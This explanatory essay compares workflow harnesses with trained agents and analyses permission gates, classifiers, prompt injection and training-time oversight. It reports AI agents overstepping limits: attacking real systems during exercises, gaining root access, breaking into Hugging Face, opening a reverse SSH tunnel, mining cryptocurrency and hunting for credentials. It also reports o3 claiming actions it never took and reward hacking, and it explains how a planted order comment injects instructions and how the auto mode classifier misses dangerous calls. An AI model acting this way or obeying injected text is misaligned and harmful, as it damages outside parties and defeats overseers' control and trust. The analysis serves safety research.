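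In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a large model's tool calls varied across attempts at seven business tasks. They recorded the sequence of calls in each attempt and counted the edits needed to turn one sequence into another, adjusted for length. Two refund attempts that both call `find_customer`, `get_order` and `refund` have a distance of 0. If one needs a second `get_order` call, the distance is one edit over four calls, or 0.25.

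They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro adapt a harness to each task for three small models. The more the call sequences varied within a task, the worse the adapted harnesses scored (rank correlation −0.96, over only seven tasks). In a controlled test on two of the tasks, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 68.0% as they added more kinds of workflow. The models still chose most of their own steps in these harnesses, so a strict script would probably have lost more accuracy.

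Developers can make the same measurement before they choose a design. If the sequences are nearly identical, a workflow also has the advantage of being predictable and easy to debug, as Sang and colleagues acknowledge. A script with three model calls takes about the same time on every run, whereas Deep Research takes five to thirty minutes. When a script makes a mistake, the developer can find the rule responsible and change it, but retraining a model to correct one decision may alter others.

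### Premise 2: training against written workflows

Tobin's main argument for training is that errors compound over long tasks, and a model trained on whole tasks learns to recover from them. ZenML's *Evolution of AI Agents* reports his example, from another interview, of a ten-step workflow in which each step succeeds 90% of the time. The whole workflow succeeds 35% of the time, or 60% if the model repairs half of its errors.

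A workflow can include checks and retries too, but only for errors that its author can define. Code can easily detect that a program has failed its tests, but it has more trouble detecting that search results answer a different question from the one asked.

Deep Research shows that end-to-end training can produce a very useful agent. Other companies, including Salesforce, have pursued the same approach. *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit et al., 2025) describes a single autonomous research agent trained there. But Deep Research's success doesn't show how much the training contributed. Fulford credits both the browsing training and the underlying o3 model, and the interview includes no comparison with o3 in a well-made workflow.

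The second premise also compares training only with harnesses written by hand. Software can now search for a better harness by trying many versions and keeping the ones that score well, so a harness can be optimised for the outcome too. A fair test would compare training the model with searching for a harness, using the same starting model, tools and budget, but such tests seem to be rare.

Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessForge*, come fairly close. They compared five automatic workflow-search methods with several ways of training the same models, and with their own method, which changes both the harness and the model. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on chained tool calls (ToolHop), questions that combine facts from several documents (SearchQA), and two tests of calling outside services:

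| Method | ToolHop | SearchQA | TMDB | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five workflow searches on each test | 44.6 | 30.3 | 45.0 | 54.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.1 | 37.7 | 61.0 | 69.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 49.7 | 39.7 | 64.0 | 71.9 |
| HarnessForge | 52.8 | 42.0 | 76.0 | 77.2 |

Training beat workflow search on every test, and supervised fine-tuning accounted for much of the gain. But the workflow searches were weak baselines. The untrained model with its original, manually designed harness scored 41.0 on ToolHop and 34.3 on SearchQA, higher than three of the five searches on ToolHop and all five on SearchQA.

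HarnessForge's own harness search did much better. Without changing the model's weights, it scored 50.3 on ToolHop and 39.0 on SearchQA, about the same as GRPO. The budgets weren't equal, since GRPO used more attempts at the tasks and the harness search used GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, to diagnose failures. Still, a good harness search can apparently match reinforcement learning on some tasks. The second premise therefore has good evidence when the alternative is a poor workflow, but little when that workflow is well optimised.

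### Premise 3: retraining and rebuilding

The best evidence that workflows don't keep their value is in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had an AI agent repeatedly revise a harness based on its results on 45 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They chose the best version using 10 more tasks and tested it on 34 unseen ones. Averaged over three models, the original and revised harnesses both scored 63.2%.

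Even on the tasks used for the search, revising the harness was a worse use of computing power than retrying the tasks with the original harness. In five attempts per task, the models solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once with the original harness and 79.0% while the harness was being revised. One explanation the researchers offer is that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that models can solve at all, so a better harness can help only a little.

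On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, instructions and tools while playing, with the same limit of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. One tool the agents wrote compared successive frames of the game.

Each of these harnesses was fitted to a single game, so the gains don't show whether a harness would work on other games. They do undermine the assumption that people have to rebuild harnesses, because the model adapted its own during the task, without any change to its weights.

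None of these experiments compared a revised harness with a trained policy, and trained policies don't transfer perfectly either. In *Harness-S* (2026), for example, a trained model kept its lead over its competitors in two unfamiliar harnesses but scored lower there than in its training harness.

A new model can also make an adapted harness obsolete. Yang, Zhao and colleagues found that one small model had trouble with file-editing tools while another sometimes wrote its calls in the wrong format, so each needed different help. They conclude that developers must repeat the harness search whenever they change models. Each search is fairly cheap, with a budget of $20, and the researchers calculate that switching from the large model to a small one recovers that cost after an average of 13 runs. But they ran three searches for each task and model and kept the best result, so recovering the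 full cost would take about 39 runs. On a budget-approval task, where the best small model saved only 20 cents per run, it would take about 300.

Training has a similar problem, because a company that has fine-tuned one model must train again to move to a newer one. The third premise is most convincing for developers who rent a model, because the provider does the retraining for them. Doria calls this "displacing complexity" from deployment to training, and expects the companies that train models to capture most of the value. Developers who rent a model can't change its weights to correct a bad decision, though they can often correct a workflow the same day.

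### Premise 4: compensation for weak models

The adapted harnesses in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* compensated for weak models. On the budget-approval task, the small model Gemma 4 scored 75.0% with a generic harness. The adapted harness gave it a step-by-step plan, removed tools it didn't need and blocked it from sending the same message twice. With these changes, Gemma 4 scored 98.3% at 8% of the cost of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 97.3%.

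Across all seven tasks, the adapted harnesses raised Gemma's average from 31.4% to 80.2%. Gemini averaged 89.7% with a generic harness but cost $1.74 per task, about 24 times as much as Gemma at 7 cents. A developer can therefore have good reason to keep code that a stronger model wouldn't need.

Results varied widely by task and model. Gemma still trailed Gemini by more than 20 percentage points on three of the seven tasks, and the weakest small model averaged only 25.0% even with adapted harnesses. Gemini might also have performed better or cost less with its own harness. Little of the help was orchestration code in the strict sense. The most common changes were added instructions and information (86%), new tools (43%) and better management of existing tools (29%).

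In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) tested more directly whether a model can learn to do what orchestration code does. They used four harnesses for answering questions about large code repositories. The first provided only tools and basic safeguards. The second added a record of progress, the third a fixed sequence of steps, and the fourth a check of the draft answer.

Training on ordinary transcripts from the full harness worked badly. Afterwards, a model with 9 billion weights scored 62.2 out of 100 with the full harness but only 16.5 with tools alone, down from 59.9 before training. One likely reason is that the harness's decisions appear in the transcript only as input. If a checker rejects a draft and the model then searches again, the model learns to search after a rejection but not to notice for itself that a draft is weak. This can't be the whole explanation, because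 training on transcripts from the tools-only harness also lowered the tools-only score, to 32.5.

The researchers therefore rewrote the transcripts so that the model had to produce the control decisions itself, such as whether it had enough evidence to stop. They began with transcripts from the full harness and gradually introduced ones from weaker harnesses:

| Stage of training (9 billion weights) | Tools only | Full harness |
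|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.9 | 66.8 |
| After rewritten transcripts from the full harness | 72.0 | 75.7 |
| After two more stages with weaker harnesses | 77.0 | 76.5 |

By the last of these stages, the extra control no longer helped. Even before training, a larger model with 35 billion weights scored slightly higher with tools alone (78.1) than with the full harness (76.2), although the full harness still helped it a little on a second benchmark. These results fit the fourth premise well, at least for this kind of orchestration.

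The results don't show that gradually weakening the harness caused the improvement, because the later versions of the model had also received more training and the researchers didn't compare them with a model given the same amount of ordinary training. GPT-5.5 both produced the demonstrations and graded the answers. The method used supervised fine-tuning, so a model can absorb a workflow without reinforcement learning.

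### Harness-1: state that stays outside

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, chose the opposite division of labour for a search agent. They trained a model with 20 billion weights to find documents for another model to use in its answer. The search model decides what to search for, which documents to keep, which claims to verify and when to stop. The harness stores every document found, removes duplicates, lists names and dates that occur in several documents, and saves the result of each verification.

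After the first successful search, the harness also puts the eight highest-ranked documents on the list of results, which the model then revises. Without this step, many early attempts at hard questions would end with an empty list and receive identical rewards.

On eight benchmarks, the model's final list contained an average of 73.0% of the relevant documents, 11.4 percentage points more than the next best open search agent. Of the larger models tested, only Claude Opus 4.6 did better. The model beat Context-1, an earlier search agent of the same size, by 7.9 points on the four benchmarks related to the training data and by 17.0 points on the other four. Jiang and colleagues think the skills transferred because the model had learned general operations on the harness's records, such as promoting a document after checking it.

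With all the harness's special mechanisms switched off, the trained model found 12.2% fewer of the relevant documents on one benchmark. This shows that the model depended on the harness, but a model trained without these mechanisms might have learned to manage without them. Giving the harness to an otherwise unchanged model raised the share of relevant documents found by 4 percentage points, which is a better estimate of the harness's own contribution.

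The designers also had to steer the model towards using the harness. When the reward included no bonus for using a variety of tools, the model learned to search constantly and neglected to select and verify documents. During training, its final lists contained about 53% of the relevant documents, compared with about 60% with the bonus. The designers were therefore using the reward to specify some of the procedure that a programmer would otherwise have written as a workflow.

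The models in *Harness Annealing* learned to track their own progress, but on tasks that took at most 32 steps and fitted into the context. A search agent may go through far more text than that, so the result doesn't show that Harness-1's records are unnecessary. Even a model that could remember all of that text would use tokens to do so, while a database stores the same list exactly and with very little compute. Keeping records in software is therefore useful even when the model is strong.

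### Changing the model and the harness together

HarnessForge improves the model and the harness together. In each of three rounds, GPT-5.5 examines failed attempts and proposes changes to how the harness handles planning, tools and memory. HarnessForge tests the resulting harnesses and keeps the best two. It then trains a small adapter for each, reusing the successful attempts from those tests as training data.

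On API-Bank, the final model succeeded 77.2% of the time in the final harness. The final harness averaged 71.9% with models from earlier rounds, and the final model averaged 71.1% in earlier harnesses. Much of the gain therefore came from the match between the final model and the final harness. A company that controls both benefits from this, but a developer who replaces either one could lose several percentage points.

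The experiments used only models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may benefit less from this kind of matching.

### Execution and permissions

Doria writes that Deep Research searches "without any external calls, prompts or orchestration". The part about external calls contradicts Fulford's description of its browser and Python tool.

The fourth premise has a similar flaw if it covers the whole harness. Even a model that made perfect decisions would need other software to run its calls. A company might also deny the model access to the payroll database, as it does most of its competent employees. Tobin accepts this. He says developers should use human-written logic to keep a model out of a database it shouldn't touch, and ZenML reports that he also suggests requiring explicit approval for high-risk tool calls.

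To decide whether training could replace a piece of harness code, developers can ask whether they would still want the code if the model never made a mistake. They could then delete the code that stops Gemma from sending the same message twice, but would keep the ban on opening the payroll database. Both may run just before a tool call, so where code runs in the harness doesn't show whether training could replace it.

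### Who can afford each approach

Anyone who can program can write a workflow. An automatic harness search costs tens of dollars, but it also needs example tasks with results that software can check. Yang, Zhao and colleagues used 20 to 40 examples per task for the search, which many small companies could collect, and the rest for testing.

Fine-tuning a small open model costs more, but a university group can still afford it. Yang, Chai and Wen used four GPUs for each later stage of training their smaller model. Reinforcement learning needs many more attempts than supervised fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in HarnessForge, the number of attempts rose from 12,000 to 45,600, and the ToolHop score rose by only 1.5 points.

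Training a product like Deep Research also takes a very capable starting model and carefully made tasks, which Tobin calls one of the hidden keys to its success. Few companies have both, though the number may be growing. Thomson Reuters, which has an interest in promoting its own model for professional work, says in its *Thomson technical report* that companies can get such results with far less computing power and staff than people commonly think.

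Doria predicted in 2025 that companies selling products built on other firms' models would have to start training models or the model providers would replace them. The programming tool Cursor had its own small autocompletion model at the time, and has since used reinforcement learning to train a full coding model, Composer. Cursor was unusually well placed to do this because its users constantly supply real programming tasks and feedback. The essay also quotes a prediction that providers of closed models would stop selling developers access to them within two to three years. As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still sell access.

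Tobin advises companies to get all they can from the providers' models before training their own. For a predictable task, a harness search is also worth trying before training a model. At the average saving of $1.66 per run, a company that runs an agent 300 times a month would save about $500 a month by switching to the adapted small model. That would easily pay for three searches at $20 each, but it would cover little of the cost of a reinforcement learning project.

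## Control over tool calls when the model decides

Suppose a shop connects a model to its orders database so that staff can ask about sales. The model may read the database but must not delete anything from it. In a script, a programmer could enforce this rule by never writing a delete command, but a model that chooses its own calls could write one at any time. The shop therefore needs another way to prevent deletions.

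### Three ways to forbid a deletion

The shop can rely on the model's training, instruct the model not to delete, or make deletion impossible. In the earlier notation, a call $a$ runs with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid H(c_t, T)) \cdot G(a)$. Training changes the weights $\theta$, an instruction changes the text $T$, and an enforced restriction either sets $G(a)$ to zero or makes the execution layer reject the call.

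A trained disposition is a tendency in the weights. Suppose the model has a one-in-10,000 chance of making a deletion it shouldn't in any one task. If the shop runs 500 tasks a day, the chance of at least one such deletion in a 30-day month is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{15{,}000} \approx 78\%$$

The shop can't be sure of the one-in-10,000 figure either, because it comes from tests, and the shop's tasks may differ from them.

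An instruction, such as a system prompt line that forbids deleting records, can greatly reduce the risk. If it cut the rate to one in a million, the monthly risk would fall to 1.5%. But it works only if it is in the model's context and the model applies it correctly. The harness may drop the line when it shortens a long conversation, or the model may treat removing duplicate orders as tidying rather than deleting.

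To enforce a restriction, the shop gives the agent a read-only database account. The database then rejects every delete command from that account, even if the model is badly trained or somebody has tricked it. But if the agent can open a file containing an administrator's password, it may be able to log in to a different account and delete the orders anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching for other credentials. Similarly, leaving `delete_orders` off the tool list doesn't by itself prevent the agent from deleting orders if the list includes a tool that runs any database command.

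### When the restriction is missing

People can believe a restriction is in place when it isn't. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four such incidents at the company, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models could attack. Therefore, only the models' dispositions could keep them inside the exercise.

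Those dispositions varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack and reran parts of the attempt, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 kept insisting that its surroundings were simulated, and stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that they were real. A third, unreleased model stopped by itself when it realised that its surroundings were real, but carried on in most reruns. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents.

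The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July, but AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed that run at AISI with simulated tools. Just before the attack, the researchers edited the summary that the model used as its record of earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued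 the attack in every sample, even with all 16.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition worked much better than information about the harm, but with so few samples, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The result may also understate the value of instructions, because developers would normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's message rather than in a summary.

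A low rate of bad behaviour doesn't always come from a good disposition. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The main reason GPT-5.5 gave in its written reasoning for holding back was that the attack would be impractical, so it might attack more often where attacking was easier. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But newer Claude models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion.

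UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### From a list of paths to a boundary

A written workflow lists its possible paths in advance. The refund script from earlier has one path with three calls, and a manager could read it before it runs. An agent with ten tools that makes between one and five calls can choose among 111,110 sequences of tools, not counting different inputs. Nobody can review all of those, so the shop has to limit what any sequence could reach through the tool list, the credentials behind each tool, the sandbox where commands run, and the permission gate.

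Checking calls one at a time isn't enough, because permitted calls can combine into a forbidden result. Suppose the shop's agent has three tools:

- `read_orders` returns orders with customers' names and addresses.
- `create_document` saves a document in the staff folder.
- `share_link` makes a document available to anyone with the link. The shop uses it for product manuals.

Each tool is harmless in its normal use. But if the agent reads the orders, saves them in a document and shares the link, it has published the customer list. A gate that checks only the tool's name would allow all three calls.

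To prevent this, the gate's decision has to depend on the history as well as the call, so $G(a_t)$ becomes $G(a_t, c_t)$. For example, the gate could require approval for `share_link` in any session where the agent has read customer records. This rule would also delay some harmless requests, such as sharing a manual after looking up an order. The shop could avoid these delays by using one agent to look up orders and another to share links, provided the first can't pass text to the second.

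Anthropic's gate for its programming agent, Claude Code, evaluates some actions in combination. It treats a chain of commands as a single action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the gate checks what the script does. It also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination, since the same command could be routine work or a leak.

### A gate that is itself a model

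That gate, called auto mode, shows why a check outside the model isn't necessarily a guarantee. Fixed rules let the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, where people can review the changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block them.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile text. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the call before deciding.

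In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous calls that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

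A blocked call can't run, but the classifier blocks only some harmful calls. If the shop's model proposed a harmful action in one task out of 1,000 and the classifier missed 17% of them, about 1.7 tasks in 10,000 would end in harm. This assumes that the model and the classifier fail independently, which they may not. When Anthropic tested auto mode on the actions from its incidents, the classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the unreleased model's. Anthropic suggests that the unreleased model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow. If so, the setting that misled the model would have misled the classifier too.

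A classifier is most useful where no exact rule works, such as deciding whether a message to a customer promises too much. For deletions, the read-only account is simpler and more reliable.

When one agent delegates a task to another, its instructions take the place of the user's messages, so the task appears to have the user's approval. Anthropic's gate therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still visible. When the second agent returns its results, the gate also checks that agent's actions, in case the agent was misled by something it read.

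### Who can change which limit

The limits on the shop's agent belong to different people, and some can undo what others have set up:

| Who | What they can change | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The disposition, by retraining; the provider's server tools | The shop's own accounts and permissions |
| The deployer (here, the shop) | Tools, credentials, system prompt, sandbox and gate | The weights of a rented model |
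| The user | Requests, and approvals where the deployer allows them | Permissions that the deployer has withheld |
| Anyone with open weights | The disposition, by further training | Restrictions on systems they don't control |

Retraining can greatly change a model's disposition. Anthropic ran eight of its production models in a simplified simulation of an attack on an outside company. None carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking carried it out in 38% of runs. A deployer that rents a model can't control this training, and each new version may behave differently, so it should repeat its tests before switching to a new version.

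If a model's weights are open, other people can also train away its reluctance to make harmful calls. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Those models don't use tools, but fine-tuning changes a tool-using model's weights in the same way. The shop's read-only account would still work, since it doesn't depend on the weights.

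Users can also remove a limit without meaning to. In September 2026, the technology YouTuber Matt Robb let Muse, Meta's AI agent, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that Muse asked for permission to message buyers, and Robb chose "Allow Always". The agent then accepted an offer, gave out Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup without telling him. When the buyer arrived, an automatic reply told him that Robb was there. The buyer left without the keyboard after about 20 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

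Meta found no breach of Robb's privacy settings. He had supplied the address himself for a message template, but he expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer. Permission to send messages covered the acceptance because an acceptance is also a message. Mint reports that Meta promised to make the permission prompt clearer.

Muse has some controls outside the model. Techlicious describes a separate system, Sentinel, that approves each of Muse's internet requests, and storage that keeps passwords hidden from it. Neither would be likely to stop a user-authorised message to a buyer. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports that Robb afterwards told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and that Muse said it would, but the agent could still break that instruction. Meta could enforce the rule by keeping the address out of the agent's context until the seller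 approves a particular sale, so that the agent couldn't reveal it before then.

Broad permissions are common among programmers too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed whole programming languages, and so in practice almost any command. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is on, so the commands go to the classifier.

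### Intercepting client tools and server tools

Requests for a client tool pass through the deployer's application, which can check the inputs, ask a person, choose which account to use, or refuse. With a server tool, the deployer mostly has to decide in advance whether to offer the tool.

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's agent that a product has made her ill, and the agent searches the web for her name and symptoms. If search is a client tool, the shop's code can remove her name before sending the query, but if it is a server tool, the search engine usually receives her name before the shop sees the query.

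There are two exceptions, but neither gives the shop dependable control. When the model requests server and client tools together, Anthropic makes the server call wait for the client tool's result. The shop could then inspect the waiting call and abandon the conversation, but it can't count on the model making a mixed request. If a long server loop pauses, the shop can decline to resume it, but the earlier searches have already run.

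Server tools can still be safer for some work. Code that runs in the provider's environment can't damage files on the shop's computers, whereas a client shell tool can if the shop hasn't set up a sandbox. It might be sensible to use a server tool for calculations and a client tool for any search that could involve customers' details.

### Hostile text in tool results

Even a read-only agent has to read text written by strangers. Suppose someone places an order and writes in the comment field that any AI system reading this must email the full customer list to a certain address. When the agent looks up the order, the comment enters its context. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

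The format marks the comment as a tool result, and training can teach the model to treat such text as information rather than as orders. But the model reads the comment and the shop's instructions in the same context, and every token there can affect the probability of the next action. Developers can't simply train the model to ignore suggestions in tool results, because many are useful. When a command fails and the error message includes an alternative, the model should often try it. The model has to interpret each suggestion to judge whether it is helpful or hostile, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

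Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure how often such attacks succeed. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the model had full access and in 5.83% with OpenAI's own gate, Auto-review.

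The results suggest that training can make a model very resistant to attacks, but they are weaker evidence about auto mode. If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160, and the difference between two and none could easily be chance. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, so attacks tailored to a newer model might succeed more often.

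Even 0.09% adds up, because an attacker can place the same text where many agents will read it. If 1,000 agents read it and each has an independent 0.09% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0009)^{1000} \approx 59\%$$

Auto mode adds two defences, both of which can make mistakes. A probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything suspicious. If the agent obeys the hostile text anyway, the classifier, which is not shown that text, judges the resulting call. In the shop's case, the classifier would receive a call to email the customer list to an unknown address, with no sign that the user had asked for this.

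Enforced restrictions limit the damage even when the attack fools the model. The comment can't make the agent delete orders through a read-only account, or email the customer list to an outsider if the agent can't send anything outside the shop. But an agent that answers customers' emails needs to read strangers' text, look up private records and send messages. The shop could let it write only to the address on the order, but the agent might still put another customer's details in the reply. Preventing that depends partly on the model's judgement or on a classifier.

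### The case for trained judgement

Permissions can't block every harmful call, and a call that is harmless in one situation may be harmful in another. A read-only account would let the shop's agent run a query so demanding that the database slowed down and customers couldn't pay. It would also let the agent look up a customer's home address for an employee whose messages make clear that the customer has broken off contact with him. The database would handle both as ordinary read requests. A well-trained model could detect the problem from the size of the query or from what the employee had written.

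Anthropic similarly argues in its September report that Claude should behave appropriately "when other layers fail". The unreleased model is a partial example. It eventually stopped its attack even though auto mode would have blocked few of its actions, but the reruns suggest that it stopped partly by luck.

The shop could instead ask a person to approve every call, but people soon stop reading the requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. To test attention, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same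 commands.

The study concerns Anthropic's own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment. They might have been more careful with their own files. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the harder cases in Anthropic's earlier test depended on what the user had authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of those. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% within this study is good evidence that frequent requests wear people out.

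Users are more careful when a decision covers more actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The shop could therefore ask a manager to approve a plan to analyse last year's orders, rather than each query in it, and ask again only before the agent does anything outside the plan. This relies on the model's judgement to write an honest plan and notice when it is about to depart from it.

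Better judgement by the model may also make approvals less effective. If only one in 10,000 requests is dangerous, the person approving them has even less reason to expect it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. They are more likely to review these changes well if the agent rarely asks them about anything else.

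## Oversight of learned tool use, in training and in service

Restricted accounts and permission gates limit a trained model's actions but reveal little about what it will try to do. A manager can learn how a three-step refund script behaves by reading it before it runs. If a model handles refunds instead, nobody can read its refund policy in its billions of weights, so overseers have to infer the policy from the rewards the model received in training, its test results and its behaviour in service.

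Oversight has to begin in training, when the model first uses working tools, often over millions of attempts. Each update strengthens some of what the model does, so training may have rewarded a bad habit many times before a company tests the model for release.

### How a reward strengthens an unauthorised shortcut

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then searched its training runs for the origins of this behaviour and described the search in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

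One training task asked an agent to give a post on a local social media site a particular "updated" time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had root privileges (full administrative control). It used them to gain root access to the machine, then changed the time directly. This completed the task, and the agent received a positive reward.

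Suppose a model makes four attempts at this task. One takes root access to set the time, one reports that the interface can't set it, and two falsely claim to have set it. If the grader checks only the time on the post, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Under GRPO, the attempt that took root access gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training therefore makes taking root access more likely and discourages the honest report as strongly as each false claim.

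Training pushes a model toward workarounds most strongly when the task is broken. If three attempts could set the time properly and the fourth used root access, all four would score 1 and the model would learn nothing from the group. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most often when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. The cybersecurity test followed a similar pattern. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

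Another training task asked an agent to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, which it copied, and it again received a positive reward.

OpenAI observed these attempts and their rewards, and measured a rise in this kind of probing over part of one training run. It is an inference that the rewards caused the rise, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports only that training "may have inadvertently reinforced" the behaviour. The inference is a good one, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well. But OpenAI also trained this model to be persistent, and agents in the cybersecurity test were more likely to go out of bounds the longer they worked, so greater persistence could have raised the rate by itself. To separate the two causes, researchers could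 train a second copy on the same tasks without rewarding the shortcuts.

Not every shortcut is wrong. Most of the cheating that OpenAI found in training consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history, which a programmer might do every day at work. To identify an unauthorised step, a grader needs information about what the agent had permission to do as well as the method it used.

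### o3 and actions that never happened

An early form of the problem appeared in April 2025 with o3, which OpenAI had taught when to call tools. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, collected the evidence in *OpenAI's o3*, published in Interconnects. The research group Transluce found that o3 described actions it hadn't taken, such as running code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that o3 could work alone for longer than other models but tended to hack its scores.

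Lambert calls this over-optimisation, which happens when the training method is stronger than the environment or reward it learns from. He guesses that the training software sometimes mistook an invented tool call for a real one and rewarded it, so the model soon learned to invent more. He also suspects that OpenAI used language models as judges, which could accept a false claim that code had run. Lambert is outside the company, and the false claims are consistent with either explanation.

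Lambert points out that invented actions are easier to check than invented facts, because the sandbox can confirm whether an action took place. A grader that compares the model's claims with the execution layer's record could give zero for any claimed call that never ran.

### ROME's tunnel and mining

*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on Alibaba's ROME model, reports that the team discovered its agent's misbehaviour when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

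The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. When the violations recurred across several runs, it matched the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the model's logs contained the calls that led to the traffic. In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets a machine outside the network control one inside it. The agent also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. The agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require it.

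Two separate records agree, which is strong evidence that the agent's own calls produced the traffic. The evidence about the cause is weaker. The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which suggests that the actions served some goal. But mining contributed nothing to the tasks, and the team doesn't compare ROME with its earlier version or report the rewards for these episodes.

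A simpler possibility is that ROME occasionally reproduced commands from its training data. That data included terminal sessions from developer forums, which could easily contain commands for tunnels or mining. If the task succeeded anyway, an outcome reward would have given those commands the same credit as the useful steps, as it did with the pointless search for the city's area. Testing the model on the same tasks before reinforcement learning would help to decide between these explanations.

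### The test-currency wallet

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a cryptocurrency trading prototype as part of a training task. It had to deploy contracts (programs stored on a blockchain) on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Deployment requires a fee in Sepolia's own currency, which has no market value. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had not supplied a funded wallet or given the model permission to spend from an account it found by itself.

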